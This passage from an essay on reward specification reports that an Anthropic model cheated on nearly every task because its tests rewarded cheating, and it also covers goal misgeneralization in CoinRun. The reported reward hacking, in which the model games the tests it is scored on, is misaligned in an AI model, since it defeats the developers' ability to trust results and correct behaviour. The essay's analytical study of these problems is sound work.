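Reward specification is still just as necessary after these results. Anthropic's model cheated because the tests rewarded cheating, and the researchers could also prevent the spread by stopping the model from learning to cheat. With the new instruction, the damage was contained, but the model still cheated on nearly every task.

The CoinRun and Anthropic results show that a developer must decide more than the reward and the learning algorithm. The CoinRun agent improved when researchers changed the levels, and Anthropic's model improved when the company's researchers changed one line of text. Both changes could count as part of specification, but the word would then cover the whole design of the training, including the text a model reads before reinforcement learning starts. Byrnes's proposed field would have to cover such choices too, because the same reward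 function can produce different goals in different training set-ups.

A correct reward is enough in the setting of the Q-learning proof, but real training covers only a small part of the situations an agent will face later. Many policies can earn the same reward in the situations covered by training and behave differently in the others, and the reward can't determine which of these policies the agent learns.
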